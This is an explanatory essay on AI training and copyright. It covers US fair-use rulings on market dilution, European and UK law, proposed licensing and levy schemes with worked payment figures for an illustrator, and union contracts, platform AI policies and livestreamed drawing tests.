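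In Kadrey v. Meta, decided on 25 June 2025, Judge Chhabria rejected Judge Alsup's analogy between training a language model and teaching schoolchildren to write. Students must each spend months or years writing a book, whereas one person with a language model can produce countless books with very little time or creativity. Chhabria thought Alsup had used a poor comparison to avoid the most important fair use factor, the effect on the market for the original work.

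Chhabria is right that scale matters, because the fourth factor concerns how much the copying would reduce demand if it became widespread. But scale doesn't fully answer Alsup. If a million new graduates each published a romance novel next year, established romance writers might lose just as much money, but few people would expect the graduates' schools to pay them. A better distinction is that the developer copied the books to build a commercial product whose quality depends on the writing in them. Chhabria makes this point elsewhere in his ruling, and the dilution argument depends on it as much as on scale.

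### Why the authors lost in Kadrey

Chhabria thought copyright owners would often win cases like this one on dilution, yet he ruled for Meta. The plaintiffs had not mentioned dilution in their complaint or in their own request for judgment. They relied on the two arguments he rejected, about reproduced text and lost licence fees. Their evidence of dilution was little more than an expert's brief discussion of articles about AI-generated books on Amazon.

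A developer that claims fair use has to prove it, and Meta offered some evidence from an expert, who found that the release of Llama 3 had no visible effect on sales of the authors' books. This was a weak test because it covered only a short period and people can write AI novels with many other models. But the authors had no sales evidence of their own.

Chhabria listed what was missing:

- whether Llama itself could write such books, or soon would
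- whether those books competed with the authors' own, such as Sarah Silverman's comic memoir
- how many sales the authors had lost or were likely to lose
- how this threat compared with the threat if developers could not copy the authors' books

Better data now exist for some of these points. The 2026 study of Amazon novels, for example, measures sales by genre, but it can't show that AI caused the fall in launch revenue. The last point is the hardest to prove, since it requires estimating how many more sales a model displaces because of the copied works.

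The authors were also a poor test of the theory because most of them were famous. Chhabria doubted that AI novels would take many readers from writers whom people seek out by name. He thought AI was more likely to stop "the next Agatha Christie" from getting noticed. An unknown novelist may therefore have a stronger claim, but she is less likely to be able to afford an economist. A class action could spread that cost, but a judge may be reluctant to treat romance writers and memoirists as one class if dilution affects them very differently.

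Chhabria's decision binds only the thirteen authors and Meta. His view that developers will often lose binds no one, because he didn't need it to decide the case.

### The Copyright Office and the case against dilution

The Copyright Office had endorsed dilution about six weeks before Kadrey, in a pre-publication report of May 2025. The Office argued that the law refers to the "effect" of copying on the market and doesn't limit that effect to sales lost to copies. It reasoned that if thousands of AI romance novels go on sale, readers will probably buy fewer of the human novels in the training data. It also thought that output imitating an artist's style could harm the artist's market, even though copyright doesn't protect style. The Office acknowledged that this was "uncharted territory", and judges don't have to follow its advice.

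Many copyright lawyers think the dilution theory is wrong. Authors Alliance, a group that favours broad fair use, calls dilution "ordinary competition" in a brief quoted in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Kang, 2026). It argues that the fourth fair use factor covers substitutes for an author's protected expression, not new books that merely appeal to the same readers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, gives the example of readers who choose AI-assisted romances over *Bridgerton*. Julia Quinn, who wrote the *Bridgerton* novels, has no right to keep those books off the market if they don't copy hers.

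Chhabria replies that "indirect substitution is still substitution". If a reader buys an AI romance instead of a human-written one, the AI book has replaced the other, even if the two share no sentences. He contrasts this with a harsh review, which may reduce a novel's sales without giving readers another book to buy. Copyright law has long excluded that kind of loss.

The Foundation is right about Quinn's rights over rival books, but whether a developer may copy her novels is a separate question. A judge could let every AI romance stay on sale and still require the developer to pay for the copying. It is harder to explain why lawful competition should make the earlier copying unlawful. Chhabria's answer is that the developer used her work to create the competition.

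Meta raised a related objection, citing two older cases in which companies copied the code of games consoles to learn how to make compatible products. Judges treated the resulting competition as legitimate. Chhabria replied that those companies needed only the functional parts of the code, but that a language model learns from word choice, word order and syntax, which are part of what copyright protects. This is a good reply for models trained on novels, and it probably applies to image generators too, since they learn from how artists compose and colour pictures.

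Authors Alliance also warns that "a legal rule does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it". If sales lost to works that don't copy the original can defeat fair use, copyright owners might use the same argument against a researcher or teacher whose copying helps other people create competing works. Chhabria tried to limit the theory by requiring a substantial effect. One parody or one student's novel would take too few sales to matter, whereas a model can generate millions of works. This requirement would protect most ordinary uses, but he gave no figure for how large the loss must be. Until judges decide more cases, the cautious choice for anyone building a large tool that relies on copying would be to buy licences.

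### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

On 29 September 2026, the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit ruled on whether AI training can be fair use. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes the ruling as the first on that question by a US appeals court. The defendant, Ross Intelligence, had built a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from judicial opinions. Its main rival was Westlaw, a research service owned by Thomson Reuters. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the legal points in each opinion.

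Ross hired a contractor to write about 25,000 training memos. Each contained a legal question and several passages from judicial opinions, labelled by how well they answered it. The contractor used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to write the questions. The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, ruled that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 of the headnotes and rejected its fair use defence, revising his 2023 decision.

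The appeals court agreed. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross had used Westlaw's material for a very similar purpose, hoping to compete with it directly. It ran advertisements comparing the two services, and some law firms switched. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) quotes the court's description of the training as "minimally transformative at best".

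These facts resemble substitution harm in one respect. Ross's search engine returned passages from public court opinions and didn't show users the headnotes. Thomson Reuters won even though it lost customers to a product whose answers contained none of its writing. An illustrator could argue that an image generator competes with her in the same way, because the developer used her pictures to build something that supplies pictures to her clients.

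A developer would have three answers. First, Montgomery-Reeves emphasised that Ross's system was not generative AI and created no new expression, whereas an image generator produces new pictures. Second, Ross had one obvious rival, while a generator competes slightly with each of a very large number of artists. Third, headnotes are less creative than most of the works in the generative AI cases, as *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, 2026) points out.

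Lawyers have drawn opposite lessons from the decision. Madigan (2026) wrote *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. The full title of Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) adds that the court "Does a Disservice to Fair Use". Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect other parties to test the ruling's reach almost immediately. The ruling binds federal trial judges in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, but not those in New York or California.

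In a footnote to Kadrey, Chhabria suggested that training a model specifically to make competing works could be less transformative than training a general-purpose one. NovelAI's anime generator is closer to the first kind of model than a general-purpose chatbot is. A visual artist who relied on both decisions might therefore do better against a company selling a specialised art generator than against Meta.

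### The OpenAI litigation in New York

The next major test of dilution is a group of lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft in New York. The plaintiffs include the New York Times, the Authors Guild and novelists such as George R.R. Martin and Jodi Picoult. OpenAI and Microsoft have asked Judge Sidney Stein to rule for them without a trial. Authors are seeking to represent other owners of book copyrights in a class action, but Stein had not certified the class as of 20 November 2026, according to Kang.

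Outside groups had submitted 56 briefs by then, with 29 supporting the plaintiffs, 19 the defendants and 8 neither. At least 44 discussed dilution. The Association of American Publishers warned that AI books would reduce publishers' sales and make their titles harder to find. Labour unions quoted an early OpenAI employee's prediction that genre novelists would worry more about being replaced on Amazon as the models improved. The prediction suggests someone at OpenAI foresaw the competition, but it doesn't show how many sales anyone has lost.

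Both sides also claim support from the earlier cases. Copyright Alliance (2026) argues that OpenAI is wrong to rely on Bartz and Kadrey, that a real market for training licences exists, and that training is not transformative. Authors Alliance filed on the other side. The R Street Institute's *Market Dilution or Market Delusion* (2026), subtitled "Competition Is Not Infringement", followed in December.

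Stein could reject dilution as a matter of law, which would remove the need to measure lost sales. He could instead accept the theory but find the evidence too weak, as Chhabria did, or send the dispute to a jury. The news publishers may have the strongest case. Chhabria thought readers care less about who wrote a news report than about who wrote a novel, so an AI summary can replace a news report more easily. If Stein accepts dilution mainly because of evidence about news, illustrators would still have to prove that image generators harm the market for their own pictures.

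### Europe and the UK

European and UK cases have mainly been about copying. In Getty Images' English case against Stability AI, Getty dropped its claim about training because it could not show that the training took place in the UK. The remaining question was whether the finished model was an infringing copy, and Getty's lost sales could not have answered it.

A Munich court took a similar approach in November 2025, in a case that the German music rights society GEMA brought against OpenAI over song lyrics. The court found that the models had memorised the lyrics and could reproduce them, and it treated the memorised text as a copy. That reasoning would not help a songwriter who lost work to AI-generated lyrics that didn't copy existing ones.

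European Union law has no general fair use defence. It lets developers copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining (analysing large amounts of material by computer), unless the owner has opted out. Exceptions like this one must not conflict with a work's "normal exploitation", so an owner could try to use evidence of lost sales. But the main questions are what the developer copied and whether the owner had opted out.

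### Licensed training and the same lost sales

If US judges accept the market dilution theory, an illustrator could use evidence of competition from AI-generated work to defeat a developer's fair use defence, but her claim would still be about the copying of her pictures. A developer that trained only on licensed or public-domain pictures does not need that defence, so the court would not reach the fourth fair use factor, market harm, however many commissions she had lost to its generator.

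This also limits how much of her loss matters in court. Chhabria wrote that the right comparison is with models not trained on copyrighted books, and not with a world without language models. In the earlier example of an illustrator who lost £6,000 a year, only the £2,000 that depended on unlicensed training would count. (If licensed pictures are also removed from the comparison, the generators might be worse and the figure larger.)

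Chhabria expected that developers who lost on fair use would usually buy licences and carry on. He was answering Meta's suggestion that a ruling against it would stop the technology. Our illustrator, however, would still lose the same commissions to a generator trained on licensed copies of the same pictures.

She would at least receive a licence fee. In principle, the fee could compensate her for the lost work, since an owner who expects to lose £2,000 in sales can refuse to sell a licence for less than that. But an artist negotiating alone has little power to demand that price.

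Developers who are willing to pay for books cannot always license them. Meta discussed spending up to $100 million on licences, but most publishers didn't hold the necessary rights and only one proposed a price. Meta then turned to pirate libraries. Chhabria thought publishers and authors would soon work out how to sell licences in bulk if developers had no free alternative.

An art-school graduate with no pictures online would get no licence fee and couldn't sue over unlicensed training, even if clients had used a generator for every cover the graduate hoped to paint.

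## Policies that address training without protecting commissions

Most policies proposed on artists' behalf set rules for AI training. They differ in whether artists can refuse and how any money reaches them, but none stops a publisher from generating a cover instead of paying our illustrator £600.

| Policy | Who decides whether a developer may copy | Who pays, and how the money is divided |
|---|---|---|
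| Permission first (opt-in) | The copyright owner | The developer pays each owner the price they agree |
| Opt-out | The developer, unless the owner objects | Nobody, unless an owner objects and then sells a licence |
| Disclosure | No change | Nobody |
| Voluntary licence | The owner and the developer | The developer pays the owner, often a publisher or stock site that may pass on a share |
| Collective licence | A collecting society acting for many owners | The developer pays the society, which divides the fee by its own rules |
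| Statutory payment | The law, which allows the copying | Developers pay into a fund, which collecting societies divide |

### Permission before training

UK law is close to a permission rule because it has no exception for commercial AI training. The government had wanted to let developers train on work unless its owners opted out, but announced on 18 March 2026 that it no longer preferred this option. In October, Caroline Dinenage, chair of the parliamentary committee on culture, complained in the House of Commons letter *AI and copyright* (2026) that the government had "yet to set out what regulatory action it intends to take".

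Developers can avoid a national permission rule by training in another country, which is why Getty dropped its training claim against Stability AI. Some developers ask permission anyway. The makers of GPT-NL, a Dutch language model, use only licensed material. But Wolters Kluwer's *GPT-NL respects copyright* points out that the large commercial developers, who earn most of the money, would never join such a scheme voluntarily.

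Under a permission rule, our illustrator can charge for her forty pictures or refuse to license them. If she refuses, the publisher can still generate the cover.

### Opt-outs

The EU lets copyright owners opt out of AI training, but only in a form that software can read. *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a study that Meta paid for, calls this a balanced approach, provided the law makes clear what counts as a valid opt-out. The law does not yet do this. Creative Commons, a licensing organisation, told the European Commission in *Key Issues* (2026) that there is no agreed standard and that existing tools are not respected. One of those tools is robots.txt, a file listing the pages of a website that automated visitors should leave alone.

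Creative Commons proposes a common standard and an EU registry of opt-outs. In *Copyright & AI*, written for a technology industry blog, Wham (2026) warns that compulsory but ineffective opt-out systems would make AI development harder and more expensive.

A registry could fix one weakness of opt-outs that apply to a website. Our illustrator can mark her own site, but she can't mark the booksellers' pages that also show her covers. A registry that identified the picture itself would cover those copies too, if developers could recognise them. It would not remove her work from models already trained.

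Opting out can also cost money. In the platform model of Luo and colleagues, a creator who withdraws her pictures from paid training loses her share of the AI revenue without gaining any sales.

The EU's highest court is considering how far the training exception extends, in a case between a Hungarian publisher and Google. Australia has been weighing an opt-out plan like the one Britain dropped, according to IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026). In the United States, whether a developer needs permission still depends on how judges apply fair use.

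### Disclosure of training data

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training data. *Who Owns the Knowledge?* (2025) explains that developers use an official template to list the websites their data came from, that the template protects trade secrets, and that developers of models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. California requires only a "high-level summary" on the developer's website.

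The UK has no such duty. More than 10,000 people signed Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights*, which asks for enough detail for creators to identify their own works. The government replied in August 2026 that it was still considering what information would be useful and what developers could reasonably provide.

Our illustrator might learn from a list of websites that a developer had visited her portfolio, but not which pictures it had copied. A list of works would help her much more. If she had registered all forty pictures in time and won her case in a US court that rejected the fair use defence, the usual minimum of $750 per work would give her at least $30,000, enough to replace the income from dozens of lost covers. But the damages would be for copying, so an illustrator whose work the developer had never used would get nothing for the same lost commission.

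The EU and California rules are too recent for good evidence on whether disclosure raises artists' incomes.

### Voluntary and collective licences

Developers already buy licences, but mostly from large rights holders. *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026), a proposal from the European think tank Open Future, argues that even a well-functioning licensing market can't cover most of the works in a training set. Such a market leaves out individual artists, because licensing their pictures costs more than the pictures are worth, and smaller developers, who can't afford large deals.

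A collective licence reduces the first problem. A collecting society, like the ones that gather royalties when radio stations play songs, signs one contract covering all its members' works. It deducts its costs from the fees and divides the rest among the members. It also has more bargaining power than a single illustrator.

The UK government is monitoring the licensing market, and Dinenage has asked what it is doing to include smaller creators in collective deals. In 2025 the U.S. Copyright Office recommended letting licensing develop without government intervention for now. An illustrator who joins a collective licensing scheme may be paid, but her client doesn't need the scheme's permission to use a licensed generator.

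The table uses invented values in Luo and colleagues' formulas to show how payment could even reduce her sales on a platform that sells both human and AI pictures. One creator's pictures have a quality of 0.8 and the other's 0.6, and the weaker creator needs to earn 0.025 to stay on the platform. The AI starts with a quality of zero and improves by training on both creators' pictures. The platform pays creators half the revenue from their own sales and, in the last column, half the AI revenue too.

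| | Before AI | AI, no payment for training | AI, payment for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers choosing the better creator | 45% | 30% | 5% |
| Buyers choosing the weaker creator | 25% | 10% | 0% |
| Buyers choosing AI | None | 60% | 95% |
| Buyers choosing nothing | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Price of a human-made picture | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Weaker creator's income | 0.044 | 0.025 | 0.166 |

AI pictures cost 0.70 in both AI columns. When the platform pays for training, the weaker creator sells nothing but earns nearly four times as much as before AI.

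That favorable result depends on only two creators sharing half of all AI revenue. On a real stock site, many thousands would share it, so each would get a much smaller payment. The platform could also lose any one of them without much damage to its AI, so it would have less reason to protect her sales, even if there were no payments. Luo and colleagues' result is a useful warning about prices, but the income in the last column is not a forecast of what a stock illustrator would earn.

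### A statutory right to payment

A statutory right to payment lets developers train on works without permission but requires them to pay. On 20 November 2026, Germany, France, Poland, Spain and 11 other EU countries pressed the Commission for a law on fair payment and more transparency about training data. *KI und Urheberrecht* (Hesse, 2026) notes that their request created no new duties for AI companies. On 3 December, thirteen countries asked the Commission to consider a statutory right to payment for creators whose works companies use to develop AI (Teraz.sk, *Trinásť krajín EÚ navrhuje, aby firmy vyvíjajúce AI platili umelcov*, 2026). *EU AI Tax Targets Publisher-Competing AI Output* (Mills, 2026) reports that draft legislation should follow in the first half of 2027, and that Germany would link payment to AI output that competes with human work.

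Open Future has published one of the more detailed proposals for a levy on AI companies. Any company selling access to a model trained on publicly available content would pay a percentage of its EU revenue into a single fund, wherever it trained the model. Collecting societies would distribute the larger part to creators and other rights holders, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers. Libraries, museums, public broadcasters and similar bodies would get a fixed share. The proposal does not specify the percentages. Open Future consulted two AI developers, Mistral and Black Forest Labs.

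In exchange, owners would lose the right to opt out for anything they publish openly. They could still keep work out of the scheme by putting it behind a paywall. That is a poor option for an illustrator, who needs strangers to see her portfolio before they will hire her.

India's trade department proposed a similar compulsory payment in December 2025, but only for registered rights holders, according to Bot Populi's *who pays for the commons*. For the UK, the University of Southampton's *UoS Creative Sovereignty Policy Brief* recommends a compulsory licence with disclosure and audits. In the United States, AI developers have no general statutory duty to pay for training.

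### What a fund would pay one illustrator

Suppose a fund pays the same amount for each of the two billion pictures that Stability AI reported using. The lost cover commission was worth about $800, at $1.33 to the pound.

| Payment per picture | Size of fund | Payment for forty pictures | Share of one cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 cents (median one Shutterstock contributor calculated) | $13.8 million | $0.28 | 0.03% |
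| 5 cents (low price paid by large technology companies) | $100 million | $2 | 0.25% |
| $1 (high price paid by large technology companies) | $2 billion | $40 | 5% |
| $20 (needed to match the cover) | $40 billion | $800 | 100% |

These figures leave out the cost of running the fund. If five developers each paid $1 per picture every year, our illustrator would receive $200 a year, a quarter of the fee for one cover, and the developers would spend a total of $10 billion a year. Writers could earn more, because an author has received about $2,500 for a training licence for one book.

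A fund could instead pay more for works that contribute more. In *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024) propose measuring how much training on each owner's works raises a model's likelihood of producing a given picture, then dividing the revenue using the Shapley value. In their experiments, the method identified the most relevant sources for generated artworks. The computation needed for an exact result grows quickly because the method compares every combination of owners, and ten owners already make 1,024 combinations.

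This would favour an artist whom customers often imitate, but each imitation would still earn her very little. Suppose a generator earns 5 cents per picture, pays 30% of that to owners, and credits our illustrator with a tenth of the owners' share. She would get 0.15 cents per picture, so customers would have to generate about 530,000 such pictures to make up for one lost cover.

Dividing the money by person instead of by picture would change the result much more. A $100 million fund pays our illustrator $2 if it is divided among two billion pictures, but $1,000 if it is divided equally among 100,000 working illustrators (an invented number). The larger payment is more than the cover was worth. But somebody would have to decide who counts as an illustrator, and the payment would no longer depend on whose pictures the developer had copied.

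### When payment leads to more creative work

Two economic models address whether society gains from paying for training. Gans (2024), in *Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, finds that copyright protection produces a better outcome than no protection when AI models are small enough for developers to negotiate with copyright owners. When models are too large for that, whether protection is better depends on how much the AI harms the original creators and how much their works improve it.

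For example, suppose a picture adds 10 cents to a large model's value and its use causes 2 cents of harm. The two sides would agree on a price of 5 cents, but arranging the deal costs $20. If the law requires permission, the developer drops the picture and society loses a net benefit of 8 cents. If the harm is 30 cents instead, free copying makes society 20 cents worse off.

Gans finds that a rule applied after the copying, such as fair use, can do better on average than either extreme. This makes sense if judges can tell large harms from small ones, but in Kadrey v. Meta the authors who sued offered almost no evidence of lost sales. The version in the *Journal of Law and Economics* (Gans 2026) assumes that copyright owners and developers can't negotiate at all. A collective licence is meant to make negotiation easier, so it could change the result.

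Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Generative AI and Copyright*, model how copyright policy affects creators and AI companies over time. Creators decide whether to supply new work, and AI companies decide how much to invest in better models. Both decisions depend on whether training is free and whether AI output can have copyright protection. *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* summarises a key result that free training can benefit society when data are abundant but backfires when new human work is scarce. Free data make current models cheaper to build, but if artists respond by making less, there is less new work to train later models on.

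Training data for ordinary pictures seems abundant. New human work matters more for subjects that keep changing, such as fashion or news. The Unsplash photographers who cut their uploads show that supply can respond, although they may have withheld pictures from one site without making fewer.

Both models measure the benefit to society as a whole, including AI companies and their customers, so a policy can score well even if our illustrator keeps losing cover commissions.

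### How training rules could still reduce lost work

Training rules could protect some commissions indirectly by making generators more expensive, worse or later to arrive.

Licence fees for training pictures would probably raise costs too little to make many editors go back to hiring illustrators. Suppose a developer pays $1 each to license two billion pictures, and customers generate ten billion pictures with the model. The licences add 20 cents to the cost of each generated picture, so an editor who tries fifty versions of a cover pays an extra $10, or about £7.50. In the earlier book-cover example, that would raise the cost of an attempt from £50 to £57.50 and the break-even success rate from 8.3% to 9.6%.

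A strict permission rule could make image generators worse or delay them, which could save our illustrator up to £2,000 a year, far more than any plausible fund would pay her. That figure is the part of her loss that depended on unlicensed training in the earlier example. The saving would shrink as developers licensed more pictures or got better results from fewer. It would also be limited because editors can already use today's generators.

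A statutory payment lacks this advantage because it guarantees developers access to the pictures. If it also replaces the opt-out, as Open Future proposes, developers can use works they previously had to leave out. Their generators might then improve, and artists might lose slightly more commissions. Artists who want to slow AI down therefore have reasons to support different laws from artists who want a share of its revenue.

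Licensing costs also burden small developers more than large ones. A $100 million bill is 1% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion a year, but twice the revenue of one that earns $50 million. Rules that require permission for training could leave a few large companies selling generators trained on the archives of a few large rights holders. A charge based on a percentage of revenue avoids most of this problem.

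### Consent and fair payment

The best case for these policies is that artists should have a say in how companies use their work, whether or not the use loses them commissions. Our illustrator can already stop a company from printing her fox on its cereal boxes, even if the boxes would bring her new clients. She may reasonably want the same say over whether a company uses the fox to train an image generator. Many creatives in the Adobe survey wanted to be asked for consent and still saw opportunities in AI, so wanting consent isn't just a way of opposing the technology.

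The argument for payment is that a developer needs pictures to make its product, just as it needs the chips, electricity and engineers it already pays for. A right to a fee would be much easier to enforce than a claim for lost sales, because the artist would only have to show that the developer used her work. Even if each artist received only a few dollars, a $100 million fund would be a real transfer to artists as a group.

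Opponents reply that copyright has never required people to pay for everything they learn from a work. Biga adds that restricting training sacrifices economic benefits, and that copyright still protects artists against AI output that infringes it. Neither that protection nor training rules would have saved the £600 cover commission, and supporters of training rules weaken a good argument about consent when they promise otherwise.

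## Policies that address lost work without changing training rules

Some policies would give the publisher a reason to hire the illustrator for the £600 cover. Others would replace some of the income she loses when the publisher doesn't hire her. Both kinds can work even when a developer has licensed every picture it trained on.

### Hollywood's union contracts

After its 2023 strike, the Writers Guild of America won a contract that removes much of the saving from AI scripts. AI text doesn't count as literary or source material, so a studio that generates a draft and hires a writer to fix it can't pay her the lower fee for a rewrite. Studios also promised to disclose AI material they give to writers, according to The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract*, and they can't make writers use AI tools. The 2026 renewal keeps these terms until May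 2030, according to the WGA. Its main AI addition requires studios to tell the guild if they license scripts to train a commercial system.

The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, also had to deal with synthetic performers, generated characters that pass for real actors but aren't based on an identifiable person. According to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), a studio that wants to use a synthetic in a human role must notify the union, bargain with it, and show that the synthetic adds "significant additional value" over the alternatives. Those include a digital replica of a real actor, who would have to consent and be paid. If a studio breaks the rules, the union can seek damages larger than an actor's fee.

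Many people had expected the union to propose a simpler rule, nicknamed the "Tilly Tax" after the AI actress Tilly Norwood. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* explains that studios would have paid into a fund whatever an actor would have earned. Suppose an actor costs $1,000 for a day and a synthetic performer costs $200. With the tax, the synthetic performer costs $1,200, so the studio has no financial reason to use it. Under the actual contract, the studio saves $800 but risks having to pay damages. If it expects to pay $1,500 when it loses, using the synthetic performer is worthwhile only if the studio's chance of losing is below about 53%. That chance is hard to estimate because the two sides did not define "significant additional value".

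Members approved the contract with 91.42% of the vote, according to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026), though turnout was about 19% (Dalton, 2026, *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*). Voice actors in television animation ratified four-year contracts in October (Ray, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts*). Under SAG-AFTRA's 2025 terms for commercials, an advertiser that generates a performance with an actor's replica pays 1.5 times the normal session fee, and other terms remove the cost advantage of synthetic performers.

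It is too early to tell whether these contracts save jobs. Studio sources told TheWrap that synthetic performers were still hypothetical for them, so the absence of such performers from films is weak evidence that the contracts work. The contracts also raise costs, which a producer can avoid by working without the union.

Visual artists have won less. The Animation Guild, which represents more than 6,000 people, agreed a contract in 2024 that runs to 2027. Perkins Coie's *Why Studios Training AI on Artist Work Has Risks* reports that the guild failed to stop studios training AI on pictures its members make at work, or to win the right to refuse AI tools. The Los Angeles Times' *Animation Guild ratifies contract with Hollywood studios despite AI concerns* (2024) reports that some of the guild's negotiators opposed the deal because they thought it wouldn't prevent job losses. Members approved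 it with 76.1% in favour (Cartoon Brew).

### Why freelance illustrators can't do the same

Screenwriters and actors can bargain together because labour law treats them as employees, but competition law treats self-employed illustrators as businesses. If illustrators agree to charge at least £600 for a cover, or to boycott publishers that use AI, they risk the same penalties as companies that fix prices. In 1990 the US Supreme Court ruled against self-employed lawyers in Washington who had jointly refused to take court-appointed cases until the city paid them more.

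Some governments have relaxed this rule. Ireland exempted voice actors, session musicians and freelance journalists in 2017. In 2022 the European Commission said it would not pursue self-employed people without staff who bargain with a company that has at least ten employees or more than €2 million in annual turnover.

An exemption would help most where a few large clients buy most of the work, as in Hollywood. Illustrators sell to thousands of publishers, agencies and private customers, many too small to negotiate with. A publisher that hasn't signed an agreement can still generate its covers with AI, and might take business from one that has. For now, illustrators' associations can offer model contracts and advice, and individual artists can ask for a no-AI clause in their own contracts.

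### Labels, filters and bans on platforms

ArtStation, a portfolio site popular with video game artists, has adopted one policy for each harm. Epic Games sold the site in August 2026 to KitBash, a company that runs 3D art platforms. Plunkett (2026), in *ArtStation Has New Owners*, describes the new owners' promise to protect pictures from AI companies and to stop AI works from clogging search results. In September, KitBash applied a "NoAI" tag to all pictures by default, including old ones, to mark them as unavailable for training. It didn't ban AI pictures, as 80 Level's *ArtStation will block AI crawlers from scraping artists' work* points out.

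The second policy, in November, addressed competition for attention. According to Creative Bloq's *Is ArtStation's new AI art policy good enough?*, artists must now declare whether a work is mainly, partly or not at all AI-generated. A filter hides declared AI works by default. Users can report undeclared AI works, and the strictest filter setting hides a work after only a few reports.

Other sites have made different choices:

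- Bandcamp, a music shop, banned music made "wholly or in substantial part by AI" in January 2026 (Ars Technica's *Bandcamp bans purely AI-generated music from its platform* (2026)).
- Itch.io, a shop for independent games, deleted terabytes of AI spam and made disclosure compulsory for tabletop role-playing games (Girdwood (2026), in *Itch.io deletes terabytes of AI spam and enforces TTRPG disclosures*).
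- Nexus Mods, which hosts player-made additions to games, chose compulsory disclosure over a ban (PC Gamer's *Nexus Mods takes the Valve approach to AI-generated content*) because a clear boundary is hard to draw (Kerr (2026), in *Nexus Mods is "pro-human creativity" but anti-banning generative AI*).
- Spotify removed 50 million tracks it considered slop or spam from its recommendations, but didn't necessarily delete them (Holt (2026), in *Spotify is dancing around its AI 'slop and spam' problem*).

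Filters and bans can reduce crowd-out because fewer AI works compete for the same viewers. Labels alone may do little, since the stock-image site that Goldberg and Lam studied labelled its AI images and sales of non-AI images still fell by more than a quarter. Platform rules don't affect a publisher that generates its own cover without using the platform.

Upload limits stop only the most extreme behaviour. In 2023 Amazon limited self-publishers to three new books a day, or nearly 1,100 a year. A romance author who reportedly released more than 200 AI-assisted novels in a year was well below that limit. A much lower limit would restrict her, but it would also restrict a small publisher uploading its old catalogue.

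Bans depend on detection, which is easiest in person. Police escorted a vendor out of the Dragon Con convention for selling AI art, according to 404 Media's *Comic-Con Bans AI Art After Artist Pushback*. Mistakes are likely online. *But Can You Draw It Live?* (Shen, Carrera and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 12,500 people correctly identified AI pictures only about 62% of the time. Suppose a site has 900 human pictures and 100 undeclared AI pictures, and a reviewer classifies 62% of each correctly. The reviewer would flag 62 AI pictures and 342 human ones, so about 85% of the flagged pictures would be human work. Experienced artists who report only obvious cases should do much better, but a filter that acts on a few reports also makes it easy to hide a rival's work by reporting it falsely.

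Artists who dislike a platform's rules can also punish it by leaving. In *Artists and creators are leaving Etsy in droves*, Foley (2026) reports goodbye messages from sellers unhappy with the craft marketplace's new AI policy.

### Whether buyers pay more for human-made work

Labels protect income only if buyers prefer human work enough to pay for it. In experiments, people seem to prefer work they believe is human. In one study that Dibia cites, 565 people rated the same paintings lower on beauty, novelty and meaning when told that AI had made them. Shen and colleagues describe an experiment by Grassini and Koivisto in which participants couldn't reliably tell human and AI pictures apart. Participants preferred the AI pictures overall, but gave lower ratings to pictures they believed were AI-made.

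Ratings don't measure what people buy, however. Shen and colleagues also cite a survey in which 79% of respondents said they wouldn't pay the same price for AI art as for human art, but we can't tell from that answer how much more they would pay for the human version. In the invented market described earlier, a human portrait costs $90 and an AI one $54, so a buyer who thinks them equally good will choose the human one only if its human origin is worth at least $36 to her.

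Businesses care about the preference for human-made work only if their customers act on it. If an AI cover saves a publisher £550 and the publisher earns £2 per copy, hiring our illustrator pays only if the AI cover would put off at least 275 buyers. Without a label, many of those readers wouldn't know that the cover was AI-generated. A compulsory label on covers might therefore help her more than a voluntary "human-made" badge on her website.

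A price premium also gives sellers a reason to lie, since passing off a $54 AI portrait as hand-drawn gains them $36. If a third of supposedly hand-drawn portraits were fake and buyers couldn't tell which, a sensible buyer would pay only about $78 for one, the average value of what she might receive. Honest artists would then lose $12 per portrait.

### Drawing live to prove authorship

Chinese commission communities have developed their own test for false claims, called an *AI duidu*, or livestreamed drawing bet. Shen and colleagues interviewed 17 people who had taken part. Someone who suspects an artist of using AI challenges her in public. If she accepts, they agree on rules and a stake, commonly two to three times her commission price, and a third person holds the money. The artist then draws a new picture on a livestream. The accuser often reveals the subject only once the stream has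 begun, so the artist has no time to generate an image to copy.

Afterwards, recognised artists and experienced buyers compare the new drawing with the disputed one and vote on whether the artist used AI. They look at technique, such as how the artist sketches a face or whether she repeats an odd mistake. In one case, 157 of 202 voters decided that the artist had used AI.

The test is better evidence than a finished picture, because a person who can't draw will struggle to hide it for two hours. But passing shows only that the artist could have made the disputed picture by hand. A skilled artist who used AI to save time might pass, and an honest one might draw badly in front of hundreds of hostile strangers. Refusing the test can also look like guilt, though one accused artist refused to show their hands on camera because they found it degrading. Another accused artist reported cyber-bullying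 to the police.

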